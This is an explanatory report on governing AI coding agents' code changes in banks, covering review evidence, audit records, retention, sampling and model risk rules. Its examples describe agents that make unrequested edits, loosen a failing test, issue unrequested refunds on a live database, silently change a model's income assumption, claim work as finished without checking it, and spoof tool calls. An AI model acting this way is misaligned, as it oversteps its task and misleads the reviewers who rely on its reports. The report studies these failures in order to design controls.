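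**Approvers often fail to notice an agent's extra edits.** Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public repositories. Only AI tools had reviewed another 23%, and people had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%. A study cited in *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) found that about 80% of pull requests co-written with AI by people who did not own the code were merged without explicit review.

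These figures are weak evidence about banks, which normally require an approval before merging. They also don't count cases where a maintainer studied a diff and merged it without commenting. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so the figures don't show that people neglect agents' work in particular.

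Other evidence suggests that reviewers are more careful with agents' code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% trusted AI-written pull requests less at the outset. If they could not verify one part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request until the doubt was resolved, against 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that offers some support from behaviour. In that analysis, people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code, though this could also mean that the code had more faults to fix.

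Caution helps only if the reviewer notices something to doubt, and extra edits make problems harder to notice. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Adding a rounding rule, a changed test and a library upgrade to a small holiday fix gives the reviewer more to check. In the survey, 42 of the 158 people who found AI-written code harder to approve mentioned its scope or volume.

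A misleading description can make an unrequested change harder for a reviewer to catch. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in only 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including some that understated the scope of the change. Those pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, which suggests reviewers often sensed a problem. But a description that accurately covers the holiday fix but omits one line about rounding might not count as a serious mismatch.

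None of these studies planted a harmless extra edit in a pull request and counted how many reviewers noticed. The premise is plausible, but the studies don't show how often it holds. A bank could measure this by adding known extra edits to a sample of its own pull requests, with a safeguard that stops them from being deployed.

If both premises hold, **approved code contains changes that nobody approved**, even if reviewers miss only a few edits. The approval process may still be useful, because reviewers may catch most extra edits, and later checks, such as replaying old transactions, may catch some of the rest.

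### Approval was weak before agents

The argument also applies to human developers, who make unrequested edits too. The change boards in the FCA's 2021 review rarely refused a major change, yet major changes caused about 2,600 incidents in 2019, as Pinsent Masons reports. A board that almost never refuses a change does little to prevent even foreseeable failures.

According to HSF Kramer, participants in the regulator's workshops blamed the higher failure rate of major changes on their complexity and the difficulty of splitting them into smaller parts. This fits the experiment in which developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Each extra edit by an agent also makes a simple change more like a major one, which is a reason to keep those edits out of the original pull request.

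Failed changes were also more damaging than most other failures. Simmons & Simmons quotes the FCA's finding that changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of the high-severity ones.

A change board would probably miss the rounding edit, whoever wrote it, because boards usually decide from a description of the change and seldom read the code.

### When volume outgrows review

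Agents can produce code much faster than people can review it. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects in which lines added rose by 281% in the first month after developers adopted Cursor, although the gain faded after two months. They also cite data from more than 10,000 developers showing that the time spent on each review rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. They note that a developer using an agent on one project opened as many pull requests in three days as in the previous three years.

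The effect on a bank is easy to illustrate with invented figures. Suppose agents make *N* changes a month, a share *p* of them contain a consequential extra edit (one that could affect customers, accounts or controls), and reviewers catch a share *c* of those edits. The number that reach production is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

| Scenario | Changes a month | Changes with a consequential extra edit (1%) | Share caught | Reach production |
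|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Volume triples | 15,000 | 150 | 80% | 30 |
| Volume triples and reviewers catch less | 15,000 | 150 | 60% | 60 |

Tripling the volume triples the number of missed edits. The fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% doubles the share that reviewers miss, from 20% to 40%. Together, the two changes raise the number of missed edits sixfold.

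The starting volume is realistic for a large firm. The incident figures from the FCA's review imply that the average firm in the sample made roughly 3,000 changes a month in 2019, before agents.

The catch rate could also be lower. If each review takes 20 minutes, 5,000 reviews take about 1,670 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 12 people. With three times as many changes and no more reviewers, reviewers would have less than seven minutes for each change.

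If the volume triples, reviewers would have to catch 93% of extra edits to keep the number missed at 10. Few banks could expect that from reviewers who have less time for each review. The bank could instead reduce the extra edits that reach reviewers. With a catch rate of 80%, it would need to cut their share from 1% to about 0.33%, a reasonable target for written scopes, narrow permissions and the scope check. It could also cap the number of open pull requests per developer, so that agents cannot submit work faster than people can read it.

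An AI reviewer could help, but not as much as you might expect given its low price. If it caught extra edits at the same rate that Opus 5.5, run at high effort, caught wrong changes, it would reduce the 60 missed edits to about 27. This assumes it is just as good at catching the edits that people miss, which may be optimistic. It would also wrongly reject about 850 of the 14,850 clean changes each month, and somebody would have to look at those.

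### The Amazon outages

Amazon's retail and cloud businesses have both had outages that the press linked to AI tools. Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to each one.

The first happened in December 2025 at AWS, its cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no rule required a second person to review its changes. This is close to letting one identity both edit and deploy. The Financial Times also reported at least one more AWS outage involving an AI tool.

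Amazon replied that the cause was user error (a role with the wrong access settings) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the disruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that the reported second outage never happened. But it also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. The two sides disagree about whether to blame the agent, but in both accounts an identity had too much access, and Amazon's remedy was a form of segregation of duties.

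In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) draws on Financial Times and CNBC reports about internal documents. An early version of one document, written for a meeting, listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. A senior vice president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the retail site.

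Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Press reports also described a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The outages do not show whether such a rule would work. A senior engineer might have stopped the change that relied on the old wiki page, but only if they knew the page was out of date or asked where the advice came from.

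## Keeping records an auditor can follow

An auditor may pick the late-fee change for testing months after it goes live. The auditor did not see the agent make the change or the reviewer approve it, and the developer may have forgotten the details, so the bank has to rely on its records. An agent can leave much more detailed records than a person does, but many of them stay on a laptop or disappear after a month.

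### From production code back to the ticket

The auditor starts with the code that is running, because starting from the list of tickets would miss every change that never had one. The deployment record identifies the build (the packaged program), and the build record identifies the commit, which is a saved set of edits. The commit leads to the pull request and its approval, and the pull request leads to the ticket. If an agent wrote the code, the commit also links to the agent's session, meaning the prompts, commands and edits that produced it.

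An agent can break this chain in several places:

| What breaks the chain | What the auditor can't tell | New or old? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works under the developer's login | Whether a person or an agent wrote the code | Old (shared accounts), now more common |
| The session log exists only on a laptop | What the developer asked for and what the agent ran | New |
| The team merges several commits into one | The order of the edits | Old, but agents make more edits |
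| The agent acts outside the repository | That anything happened at all | Old (commands typed by hand), now more common |
| The agent's summary leaves out an edit | Whether the reviewer knew about it | Old, now more common |

GitHub's cloud agent avoids the first two problems. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, and each commit message links to the session log. Users can archive these cloud sessions but can't delete them. Developers can, however, delete sessions run on their own machines, and colleagues can't see those sessions by default.

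Copying local sessions to the cloud may not help the bank. Microsoft's *Save, sync, and query session history* says that synced sessions belong to the developer's personal account and that enabling the feature doesn't give administrators access to them. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a newer, more useful option for some enterprise customers. It provides a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls from all versions of Copilot, including local ones, but the bank has to turn it on.

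If the late-fee agent saved each edit as a separate commit, an auditor could see from their order that it loosened the reconciliation test just after changing the rounding rule. Many teams have long "squashed" each pull request into one commit to keep the history tidy, but the main branch then no longer has the separate commits, according to GitHub's *Pull request merges*. The pull request page may still list them. Rebasing keeps the commits separate but gives them new identifiers, so a session log filed under the old identifiers no longer matches.

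As *Between the Commits* (2026) points out, even a complete commit history can't show an error that someone caught and fixed before committing. If the agent committed its work only once, at the end, the failed reconciliation test would appear only in the session log.

Many of an agent's actions never reach a commit. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) reports 20,577 tool uses in 45 real coding-agent sessions, but only 3,548 attempts to change a file. Most of the other tool uses were probably harmless reading and testing, but the unrequested refunds on the live database would also be in this group.

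Summaries are a poor substitute for logs. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that, in one scientific software project with formal change control, AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". Agents also report work as finished without checking it. Khan and Kumar K S examined 322 to-do items that agents had marked complete after editing code, and for 186 of them found no check between the edit and the claim. An automated classifier helped make these judgements, so the count is approximate. An auditor who reads "all tests pass" in a pull request should still look for the record of the test run.

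### What the record should contain

A sufficient record would let someone who has never met the developer reconstruct the change:

| Item | What to keep | What it shows in the late-fee example |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | Ticket, prompts, standing instructions | Nobody asked for a new rounding rule |
| Versions | The framework and the model that actually ran | Whether the bank had approved that combination |
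| Permissions in force | Files, commands and credentials the agent could use | Whether it could reach the live database |
| Commands run | Each command, with its time and result | The reconciliation test failed before the agent loosened it |
| Full diff | Every edit, including those to tests | All three extra edits |
| Human decisions | Who approved which version, and any exceptions | The reviewer approved the whole pull request |
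| Build and deployment identifiers | Links from the approved commit to the live program | Customers are using the approved version |

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format that covers much of this. When an agent's work becomes a commit, software would create a signed file that identifies the agent, its model and an accountable owner, with links to the session logs. The format can record both the model the developer requested and the one that responded, which can differ. But the ticket, the tools and the human reviewers are optional, and permissions have no field of their own. A bank would have to make all of these compulsory. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing such records, and they don't report on the system in operation.

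The bank should attach the ticket number to each session at the start, because timestamps are a poor way to match sessions to changes later. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one reused files from the other. The median gap between paired sessions was 8.8 days, and a rule that linked sessions within ten minutes of each other found only six of the pairs.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends documentation in proportion to the risk, with the goal of "traceability, not paperwork". Where AI affects areas of significant impact, the guidance suggests keeping enough records for an investigation or audit, such as prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins. A bank would need to keep much less for a change to an internal web page.

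COSO's guidance covers coding only briefly. One of its examples is a programmer who uses AI to write code and then reviews it, but the guidance leaves ordinary change management to existing standards. It is most relevant when managers rely on AI for a financial reporting control, as they might if a reviewing agent's approval counted towards a merge. In that case, COSO expects them to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how they chose any samples, resolve exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

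### What signatures and attestations prove

A digital signature lets anyone check which key signed a file and whether the file has changed since. Copilot's cloud agent now signs all its commits, which GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) presents as assurance that the agent made them and nobody tampered with them. The commit with the new rounding rule would still have a valid signature, because a signature doesn't show whether anyone requested the change. On a laptop, the agent may also be able to use the developer's signing key, in which case the auditor can't tell from the signature which of them made the commit.

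An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a piece of software. in-toto provides a common format, still under development, for such statements. Each one contains a claim about a subject, such as a program, and identifies that subject by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that uses attestations to protect software from tampering. A build attestation could show that the bank's live fee program came from the approved commit and the expected build system. This would reveal whether an attacker had swapped the program after review. But SLSA does not assess code quality, so the attestation would still be valid if the program had an unwanted rounding rule.

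SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for how a firm manages its code:

1. The firm uses version control.
2. It preserves the history and creates tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls.
3. It enforces its own technical controls continuously.
4. Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch.

A "trusted person" must be human, so an agent's approval would not count at the fourth level. If the bank treats the agent as the uploader of the change, two people have to review it. If it treats the developer who prompted the agent as the uploader, only one other person has to. SLSA allows exceptions for "trusted robots", such as Dependabot, which updates libraries, as long as no one person can control the robot's identity or code. A coding agent might technically qualify, but one developer's prompt determines what it does, so exempting it would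 defeat the purpose of requiring two people.

None of this makes the underlying record complete or true, as Kainan and Hershman point out about signatures in general. They also cite a reason to distrust agents' own logs. After OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an independent review found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Software outside the agent's control should therefore record what the agent does.

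Signing a log also doesn't stop someone from deleting it. The ledger that Khan and Kumar K S built makes gaps detectable by chaining the records together:

*hash*ᵢ = SHA-256(*hash*ᵢ₋₁ followed by *record*ᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard way to compute a hash. Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering or removing an early record makes all the later hashes wrong. The prototype checked about 126,000 records a second, which is fast enough for practical use. However, someone who controls the whole ledger could recompute every hash or delete the most recent records, so the bank should store the latest hash in a separate system.

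### How long to keep session logs

Suppose the agent made the late-fee change in January 2026. The auditor may still be working on that year's accounts in early 2027, but by default Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that companies can change this period. The auditor can't rely on Anthropic's copies either, because Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days too, and some customers choose to have it keep nothing.

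Retention rules vary. PCI DSS requires firms to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The European Commission lets firms set the period according to the purpose of the logs and the risk. US auditors must keep their own working papers for seven years, but that does not require the bank to keep an agent's transcripts for as long. None of these rules mentions agent transcripts, so the bank has to decide whether they are part of the audit log, the change record or neither.

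Keeping everything would be risky. Anthropic says Claude Code saves anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text, to a plaintext file. At a bank, that could include customers' names and account numbers. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. A central archive of transcripts would be a valuable target for thieves, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Developers may also dislike having their employer store every prompt they write.

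One solution is to filter the logs before storing them. The ledger in *Soei* keeps only selected fields and replaces suspected credentials with placeholders. It took up 20% of the space of the raw transcripts, and the researchers' scan found no credentials in it. But it leaves out the text of prompts and commands, so an auditor could see that the agent edited a file after a test, but not what the developer had asked for.

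A bank could combine the two approaches by keeping the short record for as long as the change ticket and keeping filtered, encrypted transcripts until the year's audit is finished. For a change made in January, it would keep the transcripts for about 15 months. *Bridging the Gap* similarly recommends keeping recent logs in full and compressing older ones.

Keeping secrets out of the code history is much easier than removing them later. SLSA permits removal only for legal or privacy reasons, under a documented process. In Git, the most common version control system, removing one commit also changes the identifiers of all the commits built on it. Every approval or attestation that refers to the old identifiers then loses its link to the code.

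### Testing changes by sample

A bank that makes 5,000 changes a month makes 60,000 a year, too many for an auditor to trace by hand, so auditors often use attribute tests, which check a sample for yes-or-no properties. They choose some changes from a list of production changes and look for a ticket, test results and an independent approval dated before deployment. A missing item is an exception, which the auditor has to investigate.

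If a share *p* of changes has a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes misses all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of changes with the fault | Chance that 25 changes miss it | Chance that 60 miss it | Chance that 300 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 36% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 89% | 55% |

A clean sample of 25 is still useful, because if 10% of changes lacked approval, the chance of getting one would be only about 7%. But it doesn't show that nearly all changes had approval. The chance of a clean sample barely depends on the total number of changes. If agents triple the bank's volume and 1% of changes still lack approval, the number of unapproved changes rises from 600 to 1,800 a year, but a sample of 25 still has a 78% chance of including none of them.

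Auditors can get stronger evidence by testing the software that blocks unapproved merges and checking who can bypass it. They should not rely on the "merged" label alone. GitHub warns that a pull request can get this label when its commits reach the main branch by another route, even if it never met the branch's approval rules. Actions outside the repository need a separate test. A list of deployments would not include the refunds, so the auditor would have to sample the database log.

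The late-fee change is a harder problem because it passes every attribute test. It has a ticket, passing tests and an approval from someone other than the author, and the bank deployed the version that the reviewer approved. A larger sample would not help, because this one would still pass even if the auditor tested all 60,000 changes.

The auditor would instead have to check whether the diff matches the ticket. PCAOB standards let auditors re-perform a control, which here means reading the diff afresh. But re-performing a few reviews would rarely find a problem this uncommon. In the earlier invented scenario, 0.2% of changes reached production with a consequential extra edit, so even an auditor who spotted every extra edit in the diffs they read would have only a 5% chance of finding one in a sample of 25 changes.

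If the bank records each task's authorised scope, software can check every change and list those that touched a protected file without a separate ticket. The list would include the late-fee change but not an extra edit inside a permitted file, so the auditor should still read some diffs.

Audit regulators have said little about what records an auditor should expect for a change that a coding agent wrote. The PCAOB's recent amendments require auditors to test relevant IT general controls when they test controls over electronic information, but they don't cover AI specifically, according to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that PCAOB member Christina Ho called for guidance on AI in November 2025, saying that "technology is not waiting on us". Her concern was how audit firms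 use AI themselves, including how they validate and document it. In July 2026 the board appointed an advisory council on modernising its inspections, with AI and automation as one of three topics, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

### Whether agents leave better records than people

Agents could make audits easier. A human developer who loosened a reconciliation test might leave no record of the failed run that prompted it, and might not remember it a year later. An agent's full session log would show the rounding edit, the failed test and the higher tolerance in order, perhaps minutes apart.

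*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) describes a prototype agent that keeps records as it works. The agent gives each part of a task an identifier before writing any code, then uses that identifier to connect the plan, the code, the test results and any repairs. When it repairs something, it declares which code it may edit and records any expansion of that scope, which is the kind of record an auditor of the late-fee change would want. In one set of tests, an average of 97.25% of the final records for each task had all the main fields filled in, but this figure doesn't measure whether the records were accurate.

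This is a good reason to keep agents' logs, but a detailed log doesn't replace an approval. An auditor also can't question an agent about a session the way they could question a colleague. As Kainan and Hershman note, an agent can handle the same request differently on the next run, so repeating the task may not reproduce what happened.

The volume is also a problem. The 45 sessions in *Soei* produced 102,233 raw records, about 2,300 per session. An auditor with a sample of 25 changes and one such session per change would have about 57,000 records to read. Searching them for specific patterns, such as an agent editing a test shortly after the test failed, would make more sense. The bank could run the same search before each merge, while the reviewer can still reject the edit.

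## Changing code that belongs to a risk or pricing model

Banks use quantitative models to estimate things they can't observe directly, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the value of a contract that rarely trades. The estimates affect lending decisions, loss reserves and the capital a bank must hold, so a bad edit to a model can do damage even if the program runs without errors. For this reason, model risk management adds a check to ordinary change control. People independent of the developers validate the model by assessing whether it performs as intended and where it becomes unreliable.

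It is easy to confuse whether a coding agent is itself a model that the bank should validate with whether the code it edits is part of a model. In the US, for example, current guidance covers a credit default model but not the agent that edits it.

### What the US guidance covers

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC issued new guidance for banks (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it.

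The late-fee function and the shared money function are outside this definition because both only apply fixed rules. The 2011 guidance, which this text replaced, also covered "mathematical" theories and did not require a method to be complex, so banks could read it as covering a wide range of tools (the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

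A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so coding agents are out of scope. They would fit poorly anyway, because they don't produce quantitative estimates. But the same footnote confirms that the principles apply to traditional statistical models, and the guidance makes no exception based on who or what wrote the code.

A script that fills in missing data before a model runs is harder to classify, because on its own it may be a deterministic rule. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) counted the component that delivers data and assumptions as part of the model. The 2026 text drops that description, though validators are still expected to assess data selection and key modelling choices. If a bank classified every script separately, it could exclude most of its models from the definition of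 a model, so the sensible reading is that code belongs to a model if changing the code can change the model's estimates.

The guidance has little formal force. It is mainly meant for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, but the OCC and FDIC narrowed that power with a new rule in August 2026. As the OCC (2026) describes the rule, examiners can formally require a bank to fix a practice only if it breaks a banking law, or if it is imprudent and has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably do so. A badly controlled edit to a small model would rarely meet that test.

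The guidance also has almost nothing on changes to a model's code. It lists the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates a model. The 2011 version, by contrast, called for rigorous change control over the code, so that only approved parties could alter it and the bank could audit a log of every change. It also called for banks to validate material changes and review each model at least once a year. US banks still have to control changes to model code, but that duty now comes mainly from the general rules on information security and financial reporting.

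More guidance may follow. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

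### Changes to models in the UK, Canada and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines a model more broadly. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The definition includes qualitative as well as numerical output, so a coding agent could arguably count as a model. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex deterministic methods that materially affect business decisions. It expects independent validation of material model changes but leaves banks to decide which changes are material.

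Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, includes AI and machine learning in the definition of a model in its revised Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks. OSFI expects institutions to review changes to their models in proportion to the risk, and sets no numerical threshold. It has a separate process for approving the models that banks use for capital.

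The EU has numerical thresholds, but only for models that determine capital. They depend on how much a change lowers risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's loans and other assets after adjusting each for its risk. Lower risk-weighted assets mean that the bank needs less capital. For credit risk models, Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sets three levels:

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted assets for credit risk | Other triggers |
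|---|---|---|
| Get the supervisor's approval first | At least 1.5% across the whole group, or at least 15% for the loans the model covers | Listed changes, such as a new fundamental method of estimating default probabilities |
| Notify the supervisor at least two months ahead | At least 5% for the loans the model covers | A second list of less serious changes |
| Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year | Any smaller effect | None |

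An increase in risk-weighted assets does not trigger any of the percentage thresholds. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the stricter category, and it may not split one change into several to stay below a threshold. The UK kept these thresholds when it left the EU. The EU and the UK have both been revising their capital rules, so a bank should confirm the figures before relying on them.

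An unrequested edit can cross one of these thresholds unnoticed, because nobody calculates the capital effect of a change when the task is only to make a program faster.

### An agent speeds up a default model

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of personal loans to 100,000 customers. Every night a model estimates each customer's probability of default over the next year. The run takes six hours, and a developer asks a coding agent to make it faster. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

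The bank has no recorded income for 10,000 of the customers, who owe $1 billion in total. The existing code goes through them one at a time and enters an income of $24,000 for each. The model's developers chose this low figure because customers with no recorded income had defaulted more often than others. The agent replaces the slow loop with a library function that fills all the gaps at once, using the median income of $48,000. The run now takes 20 minutes. In its summary, the agent reports the faster data preparation but doesn't mention the new income value.

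In this model, doubling a customer's income halves the odds of default. A customer with a 4% probability of default has odds of 1 to 24. The edit changes the odds to 1 to 48, which is a probability of 1 in 49, or 2.04%. If the other 90,000 customers have a 2% probability each, and the bank loses half of any loan that defaults, the results are:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability with no recorded income | 4.00% | 2.04% |
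| Predicted defaults in that group | 400 | 204 |
| Predicted defaults among all customers | 2,200 | 2,004 |
| Expected loss on that group's loans | $20.0 million | $10.2 million |
| Risk-weighted assets for all the loans | $6.52 billion | $6.45 billion |

The model now rates customers with no recorded income as about as safe as everyone else. If the bank sets interest rates from these estimates, it will undercharge those customers, and applicants with low incomes will get better terms by leaving the income field blank. If the bank also uses the script to prepare data when it next refits the model, the 10,000 wrong incomes will distort the model's income effect, and with it the estimates for customers whose real incomes are recorded.

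A back-test compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. Suppose 2,200 customers default over the next year, as the old code predicted. That is 9.8% more than the new code predicted, so the model would pass if the bank tolerates a 10% gap. The problem is obvious only in a separate back-test of customers with no recorded income, where defaults are nearly double the forecast. Even then, the bank has to wait a year for the outcomes. The first annual back-test after deployment may miss the problem entirely, since it may use forecasts that the old code produced a year earlier.

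**Capital.** For ordinary retail loans, the EU formula for the capital requirement per dollar lent is

*K* = *LGD* × [*N*((*G*(*PD*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *PD*]

*PD* is the probability of default and *LGD* is the share of the loan lost in a default. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. The formula estimates the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, then subtracts the expected loss. *R* measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together, and the rules set it higher for safer borrowers, which partly offsets the effect of a lower *PD*. Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 × *K* for each dollar lent.

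Halving the default probability therefore cuts risk-weighted assets for the affected loans by only about 10%, from 72 to 65 cents per dollar. Across the whole portfolio, they fall by 1.1%, or $75 million, which lowers the capital requirement by $6 million at the basic rate of 8%. A 1.1% fall is well below the EU threshold for advance notice. The fall would not reach the 15% threshold for approval even if the bank had no recorded income for any customer.

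Based on size alone, the bank could report the edit at the end of the year, but the supervisor could object that it is on one of the lists of changes that need approval or notice whatever their size. The $9.8 million fall in expected losses is larger than the capital effect and would lower the bank's loss reserves if the bank calculates them from the same estimates. A capital threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether the bank should revalidate the model.

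### When to revalidate, and why unit tests are not enough

A unit test runs a small piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the result. The tests for this script might check that no income is blank afterwards, that no customers are missing, and that recorded incomes are unchanged. The agent's version passes all three.

A good set of unit tests could catch this edit, because a test that expected exactly $24,000 would fail. But the agent might then change the expected value to $48,000, much as the late-fee agent loosened the reconciliation test. A unit test also can't establish whether $24,000 is a good choice. That depends on how often such customers default, which is for the validators to assess.

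Whether the model needs revalidation should depend on a comparison of the old and new estimates, made before anyone merges the code. The ticket was for a faster version of the same model, so every customer's estimate should stay the same. If 10,000 estimates fall by half, the agent has changed the model, even though the ticket describes a technical improvement. This is the same kind of behavioural check as replaying past transactions through old and new fee code, but it is easier to interpret because there should be no differences.

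The simplest fix is to keep the faster method and restore the old value. Filling every gap with $24,000 in a single step is just as quick as using the median, so the task didn't require a new value.

If someone at the bank thinks the median is the better choice, they can propose it as a model change. The validators could then use what the Federal Reserve and OCC called parallel outcomes analysis in 2011, which compares the forecasts of the original and adjusted models with real outcomes. They can use past customers whose outcomes the bank already knows, so they don't have to wait a year. If those customers resemble the current ones, then for every 10,000 with no recorded income, the old code will predict about 400 defaults, the new code will predict 204, and about 400 will have defaulted.

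### Reference outputs, tolerance bands and a code register

**Frozen reference outputs** make the comparison routine. The bank keeps a fixed set of customer records and the estimates that the last validated version of the model produced for them. Whenever the code changes, the build pipeline runs the new version on the same records and compares its estimates with the frozen ones. Freezing intermediate values too, such as the filled-in incomes, helps show where a difference began.

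The records need to include unusual customers. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 with no recorded income, which is plenty. But if only one customer in 1,000 has no recorded date of birth, the sample has a 37% chance of including none of them. The bank should add rare cases like this deliberately, and it can use invented customers to avoid storing personal data. The agent should have no write access to the records or the expected results.

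Tolerance bands are necessary because faster code often does the same arithmetic in a different order, which can change the last few digits of a result. The bank might accept a difference of one part in a million for each customer, but it should not rely on a band around the average. In the example, the average default probability falls only from 2.2% to 2.0%, which a band of a quarter of a percentage point would allow.

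The comparison should also use the last validated version as its baseline, not the last release. Ten releases that each lower the estimates by 0.5% would together lower them by almost 5%, even though each one stayed within a 1% band. Only the model's owner should be able to widen a band.

Pricing models that use random simulation need wider bands. Such a model might value a derivative by simulating a million paths for market prices and averaging the results. An agent can make it much faster by simulating 10,000 paths instead, but this makes the random error ten times as large. A single price may still look reasonable, so the bank should price the same contract many times and check how much the results vary. It can also compare the results with those of a slower, more accurate model. The 2011 guidance recommended such benchmarks for pricing models, including benchmarks that take too long to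 run every day.

**A register linking code to models** lets the pipeline determine which comparison to run. The Federal Reserve describes keeping a model inventory as common practice among banks, but an entry for a "personal loan default model" may not show which scripts prepare the model's data. The register should link each model to its files, shared functions, data tables and library versions. When the agent edits the income script, the pipeline can find every model that uses it, run those models' reference tests, and notify their owners if the results differ.

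Software can build much of the register by tracing which programs call which functions. It will miss some links, such as when one system writes a file overnight and another reads it in the morning, so people have to add those by hand. A complete register could also overwhelm the validators if every upgrade went to them, since a shared date library may feed dozens of models. The reference tests solve most of this problem because an upgrade that changes no estimates can go through ordinary change control.

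None of these controls can show whether the original model was sound. If the frozen estimates are wrong, the comparison will pass code that reproduces the error and flag a correction as a fault until the validators approve it.

### Whether leaving agents out creates a gap

Supporters of the US exclusion argue that the old framework could not have worked for this technology. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, says the tools are nearly impossible to validate before deployment because vendors update the models continuously and users apply them to tasks the developers never anticipated. It also warns that a bank may be less safe if slow validation keeps it from using AI to defend against hackers who use AI freely.

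Under the guidance, banks are still expected to cover excluded tools in their general risk management, and examiners can ask about those tools. By June 2026, examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). FINOS, an open-source software group for the financial industry, calls the exclusion a chance to comment on future rules and "not a retreat" in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026). As of December, the OCC's list includes no request for comments, which makes that view harder to hold than it was in May.

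Critics accept that the old rules fitted language models badly but object that the agencies put nothing in their place. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, points out that under the 2011 guidance each model had a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents each work from the previous one's output, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general also want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

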